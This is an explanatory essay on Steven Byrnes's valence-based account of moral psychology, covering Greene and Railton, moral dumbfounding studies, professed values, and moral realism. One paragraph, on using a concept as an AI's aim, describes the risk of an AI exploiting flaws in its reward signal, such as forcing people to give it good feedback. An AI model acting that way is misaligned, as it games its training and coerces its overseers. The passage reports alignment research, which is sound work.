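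Greene's fourth step needs the further premise that deliberate reasoning does better than feeling on unfamiliar problems. Kahneman and Klein report some evidence that seems to support this. One puzzle asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, and between about half and 90% of students, depending on the university, give that answer. A moment's arithmetic shows that the total would then be $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. In 136 studies that compared formal methods with human experts, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, the formal methods were more accurate in 63, equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8.

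But a formula of this kind also needs data from many similar cases and stops working if conditions change, so it can't help much with an unfamiliar problem. The rules of arithmetic, by contrast, hold even for prices that nobody has seen before. People who reason about ethics have few such rules that they all accept, and on Byrnes's account, they have to judge each step partly by how it feels. They may still do better than someone who trusts their first reaction, because they can notice that two of their feelings conflict or that a feature means something different in the new situation. Anna could work out that the gap is dangerous if she knew something about the sea and thought about why waves weren't breaking there.

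To decide between Greene and Railton, researchers could change what an act does and measure people's first reaction to it. Suppose volunteers spent several days using a lever that gave someone else a burst of unpleasant noise. The researchers would then rewire the lever in front of them so that pulling it stopped the noise instead. If the volunteers' discomfort disappeared before they used the lever again, their feelings would seem to depend on a model of what it does, as Railton expects. If the discomfort faded only after many pulls, that would favour Greene. People in the pretend violence experiment also knew that the acts were harmless, and they still reacted badly. This gives Greene some support, but researchers haven't ruled out embarrassment or vivid imagination as the cause.

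The footbridge dilemma, a well-known puzzle in ethics, could also help. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing him would be wrong, although most would divert the tram onto a side track where it would kill one person. Greene thinks that pushing sets off an automatic alarm. If people objected just as strongly to waving the man onto the track, an alarm about pushing couldn't explain their objection. They might instead be responding to what usually happens when someone treats a bystander like this, as Railton's view would suggest. But Greene pointed out in his 2017 reply that such stories often break the usual connection between acts and their consequences, so an intuition that is right about ordinary life may be wrong about the puzzle.

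These experiments could show how flexible people's feelings are, but not whether it is right to push the man. To call an intuition about a new problem mistaken, we need a standard to judge it by, and the two sides may not agree on one. Without an agreed standard, it seems fair to require less justification for trusting a feeling when the connection it was learned from still holds, and more when someone has a specific reason to think it no longer does. Railton is probably right that our feelings can handle some problems that look strange, and Greene is probably right about acts such as releasing a bomb from a great height, which can do enormous harm without any of the signs of harm that people learned from.

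### A concept as the aim of an AI

In a 2023 post, Byrnes considered using concept valence to give aims to a future AI that learns and makes decisions roughly as he thinks the brain does. Its developers would find whatever represents "human flourishing" in its world-model and give that concept a strongly positive valence, so that plans involving human flourishing would appeal to the AI. He called this a plan for "mediocre" alignment, and doubted whether the concept would still guide the AI well once it started inventing plans unlike anything it had learned the concept from. In August 2025, he wrote that he had no elegant solution to a dilemma about how the AI's desires should change after that. If the AI keeps adjusting its desires to match its reward signal, it may exploit mistakes in that signal, for example by forcing people to give it good feedback. If the developers limit those adjustments,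 the desires it already has must extend to new situations without being corrected, and the result may depend on the order in which it happens to learn and think about things.

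## Checking and changing one's own evaluations

People can dislike their own desires and try to change them. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit. Sometimes the idea of a cigarette attracts him, so he has one. He notices that these urges are keeping him from quitting, and he comes to dislike them. Psychologists call such urges ego-dystonic, meaning that they clash with how the person would like to be. A tendency that someone is glad to have, such as honesty, is ego-syntonic.

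A smoker who dislikes his urge to smoke still has the urge. On Byrnes's account, the dislike is one more feeling that can affect the valence of a thought, and it has much effect only when the smoker is thinking about himself. The thought "maybe I'll go and smoke" attracts him if it comes to mind with the taste of the cigarette, and he lights up, but it puts him off if he pictures himself as a man giving in again. He will probably think of smoking in both ways on the same day, and what he does depends on which he is attending to and how strong each feeling is.

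Byrnes thinks people often confuse themselves by talking about an urge they dislike as though it came from outside them. By the definition in *Valence & Beliefs*, a smoker who wants to quit still lights up voluntarily, because he does it when the thought of smoking attracts him. His wish to quit also works through valence, so it isn't a separate mechanism that could overrule the urge.

### Why people profess better values than they act on

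Saying "I'm going to quit" is also an action, and Byrnes thinks the brain judges it like any other. Someone about to say it thinks about how the listener will take it and what saying it implies about themselves. Quitting itself is less vivid because it will happen at some indefinite time.

Suppose the smoker gives a valence of +5 to being someone who has quit and −6 to going without cigarettes. At dinner with his sister, he is mostly thinking about the kind of person he wants to be, so being someone who has quit gets a weight of 0.8 and going without cigarettes gets 0.2. The thought of announcing that he will quit has a valence of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−6) = +2.8, and he announces it. An hour later he is alone with a packet of cigarettes, and the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The thought of leaving the packet alone has a valence of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−6) = −2.7, so he drops the thought and smokes. He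 was sincere at dinner, and the two valences he started with haven't changed since.

Byrnes therefore expects people's professed values to follow what they like to see in themselves more closely than their actions do. He suggests defining someone's values as whatever they say when asked, unless they are joking or lying. By this definition, a person can value being a good friend and still be a bad one. Byrnes would expect such a person to feel bad about it, deny it, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. He would conclude that they didn't hold the value only if they did none of these things. This is hard to test, because someone who avoids thinking about whether they are a good friend may look just like someone who doesn't care.

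Researchers could test this part of Byrnes's account by asking smokers whether they intend to quit, with an open packet of cigarettes in front of half of them. If he is right, those who can see and smell the cigarettes should be less likely to say yes.

### Whether reflection is more than further feelings

Suppose a woman is deciding whether she should give more to charity. She imagines a child suffering and gets upset. She likes the idea of thinking the question through carefully, but she also likes the idea of trusting her gut. She wonders what her friends would think if they could read her mind. Then she notices that some of her preferences conflict, and she keeps thinking until one of them gives way. Byrnes says that each of these thoughts has its own valence and that the brain keeps learning throughout. On his view, careful reflection consists of more thoughts of the same kind as the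 first reaction, and no separate process without feelings takes over to make the decision.

Rationalists in moral psychology hold that people reach moral judgments by applying principles to cases, and that nobody should keep a judgment without a reason for it. On this view, reasoning can correct a feeling by a standard that doesn't depend on it, such as consistency. If a man believes that all lies are wrong and also that he was right to lie to his aunt about her hat, he contradicts himself however he feels about the lie.

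Byrnes could accept that the contradiction is a fact but say that the man will act on it only if contradicting himself bothers him. That is probably true, but it doesn't make consistency a matter of feeling. A cook checks a roast's temperature only if he cares how the roast turns out, but his caring doesn't change the temperature. Consistency is still a limited standard, because it doesn't determine which of his two beliefs the man should give up. He could remove the contradiction by deciding either that some lies are fine or that he shouldn't have lied to his aunt.

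### Keeping a verdict after the reasons fail

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) reported that many people keep a moral verdict after losing all their reasons for it. If the verdict depended on those reasons, they should have changed it. The researchers interviewed 31 University of Virginia students about stories designed to describe harmless but offensive acts. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, both at college, decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

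Students who disapproved had to defend their verdict against an interviewer playing devil's advocate. If they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out harm. If they said it was disgusting, the interviewer replied that this didn't make it wrong. The share of students who said the siblings' behaviour was OK rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Many of the rest said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the verdict and that people look for reasons afterwards.

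Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students still had reasons but had stopped mentioning them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (about 25) or that they and those close to them would suffer no bad consequences (20).

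Next, they interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as in the original study, but gave them a list of possible reasons to choose from. One option on the list was to say that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer then told them it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". These were the results:

| What the students did | Number |
|---|---|
| Disapproved of the siblings' behaviour | 21 |
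| Disapproved and heard the counterargument | 19 |
| Changed their verdict after hearing it | 0 |
| Disapproved and dropped at least one reason | 17 |
| Disapproved and said they had no strong reason | 15 |
| Disapproved and still didn't believe there would be no bad consequences | 21 |

Most of these students would have counted as dumbfounded in the original study, though all of them still expected harm. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured to drop them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. Some had even dropped reasons that the counterargument didn't refute. Someone who condemns drunk driving because it could kill people needn't change their mind on hearing that one driver got home safely. Similarly, 12 of the 21 had said that the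 siblings could have suffered emotional harm, which would be true even if they hadn't.

In a third study, 53 students judged the story and, four weeks later, said whether they believed it was harmless and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Only 14 students believed both that the story was harmless and that harmless acts are acceptable. Four of these 14 had disapproved of the siblings' behaviour, and the researchers interviewed them:

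- One changed her verdict about the siblings.
- One decided that harmless acts can be wrong after all.
- One said he had only meant that society disapproves.
- One kept both his verdict and the principle that contradicted it.

Royzman and colleagues conclude that only one student in 53 was really dumbfounded. This shows that the original interviews greatly overestimated how many people have no reasons for their verdict. But it doesn't show that people without reasons usually change their verdict, because only three students had no reasons and one of them kept his verdict. *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) objects to excluding everyone who endorsed a reason, because endorsing a reason doesn't mean that it produced the verdict. People may expect harm because they already think the act is wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, but say that someone who sincerely expects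 harm still has a reason.

They also dispute another part of the original study, in which students refused juice after the interviewer dipped a sterilised cockroach in it. The original researchers counted students who kept refusing as dumbfounded, because the juice was safe. But finding a drink revolting is a good reason not to drink it. Whether revulsion is also a reason to condemn somebody else's behaviour is a moral question, and some people believe that disgusting acts are wrong even if they harm nobody.

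Politicians can also reject an idea without giving much of an argument. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Scottish committee that rejected a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults in less than a minute in 2016. The committee didn't discuss the petition's arguments, including one about personal autonomy. Its members may have had no answers to these arguments, or they may have had answers but seen no need to give them, so their silence is as hard to interpret as the students'.

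Other findings make it doubtful that people usually condemn things without reasons. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when they had to justify a judgment of the person who did something offensive than when they had to justify a judgment of the act. Some people may therefore be objecting to what the act suggests about the person's character. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, making people feel disgusted had only a small effect (0.11 standard deviations) on their moral judgments across more than 50 studies, and no effect once researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In Royzman's third study, disgust predicted disapproval by itself, but not once the researchers took into account whether students believed the siblings' relationship would be unharmed.

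Haidt and Björklund also reported that giving people an extra mental task made them more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts (quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*). This suggests that explaining a verdict takes more effort than keeping it. But people may still have reasons for their verdicts that they can't put into words while distracted.

None of this refutes Byrnes's account, which allows people to have reasons for their judgments. If a student condemns the siblings because she expects them to be miserable, her expectation is a belief, but it affects her judgment because she dislikes the thought of their misery. The two women who changed their minds are more relevant to his dispute with the rationalists. Both saw that they had contradicted themselves, and one gave up her verdict while the other gave up her principle. Noticing an inconsistency can therefore lead someone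 to correct a judgment, but it can't explain why the two women chose differently. Byrnes would say that the options felt different to them. Two people are too few to count as evidence for that explanation, so they only illustrate it.

### Asking what exactly the proposal is

Byrnes recommends making a habit of asking about specifics before relying on a feeling about a broad concept. These include what exactly is being proposed, what it would lead to, intended or not, and which version of the concept is meant. "Communism" could mean Stalin's version, Deng Xiaoping's or the way a small band of hunter-gatherers lives, and someone who hates the word may feel differently about each. He also suggests that people who think they have just won a point ask which specific claim the point was about, since the other person may never have disagreed with it.

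In the weighted sum, asking these questions shifts weight from the broad concept to particular features of the plan. Byrnes expects people who keep asking them to develop weaker feelings about vague concepts and stronger ones about specific features. This is plausible, because people get clearer feedback about something specific, such as living next to a four-storey building, than about "development".

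Byrnes also gives advice for people who don't like looking for flaws in their own plans. They can try to make being wrong less painful, for example by not tying their identity to their beliefs. They can also learn to take pride in being someone who always asks why a plan might fail, and spend time with people who admire that. The aim is to make the search attractive enough overall that they keep doing it. He thinks this advice is especially needed in politics, where mistakes seldom hurt the person who makes them.

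His account of professed values suggests that this advice could go wrong. Almost everyone likes to think of themselves as open-minded, and saying "I always look for my own mistakes" is much easier than looking for them, so a person could get all the pride just from saying it. Basing the pride on something other people can check, such as a list of objections written before each decision, would probably help.

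### Jam and the cost of giving reasons

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) is the usual source for the warning that analysing a preference can spoil it. The study compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the procedure. The students tasted five jams that the researchers had chosen to range from good to bad in the experts' opinion. Half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote why they had chosen their university subject. Then they all rated the jams.

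The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who hadn't explained their tastes, but only 0.11 for those who had. With five jams, a student who agreed with the experts except for swapping their first and third choices would have a correlation of 0.6. Swapping the first and fourth instead would lower it to 0.1.

One explanation is that people gave too much weight to whatever was easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam was. The formula for a plan's valence allows for this, since giving reasons could change the weights without changing how much anyone likes chunks. Someone who follows Byrnes's advice when choosing a flat could make the same mistake, because they can easily describe the rent and the floor area but may forget how much they liked the light in the kitchen.

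The result may partly come from the procedure. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the tastes or forgotten them. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam, and they agreed better with the experts. Five students are too few to settle the question, but their results suggest that the delay could have mattered.

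Experts' preferences are also an odd standard for judging whether someone is wrong about which jam they like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons isn't necessarily harmful, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. But they argued that the change can still have bad consequences, because they assumed that people left to themselves often choose well enough. People's later satisfaction with their choice would be a better test than their agreement with experts.

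Wilson and Schooler's second study was about choosing college courses, a more serious choice than choosing jam. According to *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions* (2009), students who didn't have to examine their feelings about the courses remembered more of the important course information and were more likely to register in advance for highly rated courses. The study had 243 students, so it deserves more weight than the jam study, though it too judged choices by other people's opinions.

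Other researchers went further and claimed that people choose better if they stop thinking about a decision. In an early experiment by Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after being distracted by another task, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. But those who deliberated had to rely on their memory of 40 facts about the cars, shown in random order. *On making the right choice* reports a replication with 399 people that found no advantage for distraction, and a meta-analysis in which the advantage appeared only in studies with small samples. According to the MIT Press Reader, when researchers asked people how important each feature was to them, most chose the car that their own answers favoured, whether or not they had deliberated.

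These failures undermine the popular lesson that people should think less about complicated choices. They don't refute the jam study, because explaining one's tastes isn't the same as deliberating. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that an unexamined choice is sometimes worth making.

Byrnes's questions also differ from the task in the jam study, because "Which kind of communism?" is about what someone is judging, not why they like or dislike it. His advice therefore seems safe for laws and business plans, whose important features people can mostly put into words. For a jam or a flat, people can use his questions to check that they have the facts, then taste the jam again or revisit the flat before deciding.

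### Whether everyone's reflection would lead to the same morality

Even if people reflected for as long as they liked and avoided all these mistakes, Byrnes doubts that they would agree about what is right. He says he is far from an expert on the foundations of ethics, but his reasons form an argument:

1. Reflection runs on valence, which depends on a person's innate drives and history.
2. Nothing in this process guides it towards a morality that is independent of human drives and culture, so arriving at one would be a coincidence.
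3. Reflection changes its own rules as it goes, so the result may depend on the order in which a person has their thoughts, or they may go round in circles.
4. Drives differ in strength from person to person, and many moral questions set one drive against another, so people who do reach a settled view may reach different ones.

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. They could accept the first premise, since people may need feelings to discover moral truths that don't depend on those feelings. Similarly, a scientist's curiosity comes from her brain and leads her to discover facts that don't depend on her brain.

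They have more reason to reject the second. People can find out which numbers are prime, even though evolution didn't select for that knowledge. Byrnes thinks this comparison fails because axioms determine what follows from them, whereas moral reflection is much messier. But a realist could say that morality is about what makes lives go well or badly. The drive that marks pain as bad would then be responding to something that really is bad, and this would be no coincidence. Strictly speaking, Byrnes's premise concerns only a morality that has nothing to do with human drives. This reply is promising, but it needs an argument that other people's pain is bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to care about it, including people who don't care.

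The third premise is the most original. Suppose Ruth loves her dog and eats pork. On Monday she remembers how a salesman once argued her into a bad investment, and she comes to like the idea of trusting her gut over arguments. On Tuesday she reads that it is inconsistent to love dogs and eat pigs, and she dismisses this as another clever argument. If she had read it on Sunday, before remembering the salesman, she might have given up pork and felt proud of following an argument to its conclusion. The memory might then have taught her only to check arguments more carefully. Ruth has the same drives and learns the same facts either way, but the order changes her morals and how she judges arguments.

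A realist can answer that Ruth hasn't finished reflecting. If she knew that the order of her thoughts mattered, she could imagine having had them in the opposite order and ask which result she trusts more. This would remove some effects of the order, but she would have to compare the results using standards she already has, and the order of her earlier thoughts may have affected those too. Byrnes shows only that there is no obvious reason for such differences to disappear, not that they would last through unlimited reflection.

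His fourth premise rests only on his impression of how people differ. If he is right, a more compassionate and a less compassionate person could agree on every fact about a burglar and still disagree on how far to forgive him. The realist can say that at least one of them is mistaken. Their disagreement doesn't prove that there is no truth, since people can disagree for ever about a historical event that happened in only one way. But the truth would be hard to find, because they would need a way to tell whose compassion has the right strength.

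Realists might point to the abolition of slavery as evidence that people move towards moral truth. Byrnes worries that changes in values from one generation to the next are more like a random walk, and look like progress only because we judge them by our current values, which those changes produced. Societies with no contact all coming to reject slavery after thinking about it would be better evidence for realism, though they might also do so because all humans have similar drives.

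Byrnes doesn't think people should stop caring about justice if there is no moral truth. He compares wanting justice for the oppressed with wanting to sit down after standing too long, because both wants depend on valence. A tired demonstrator still has to decide whether to stay or sit down, and the lack of a moral truth would be no reason to sit down. A moral realist could agree, but add that it would be no reason to stay either. The demonstrator may also want to know which they ought to do, as well as which they want more.
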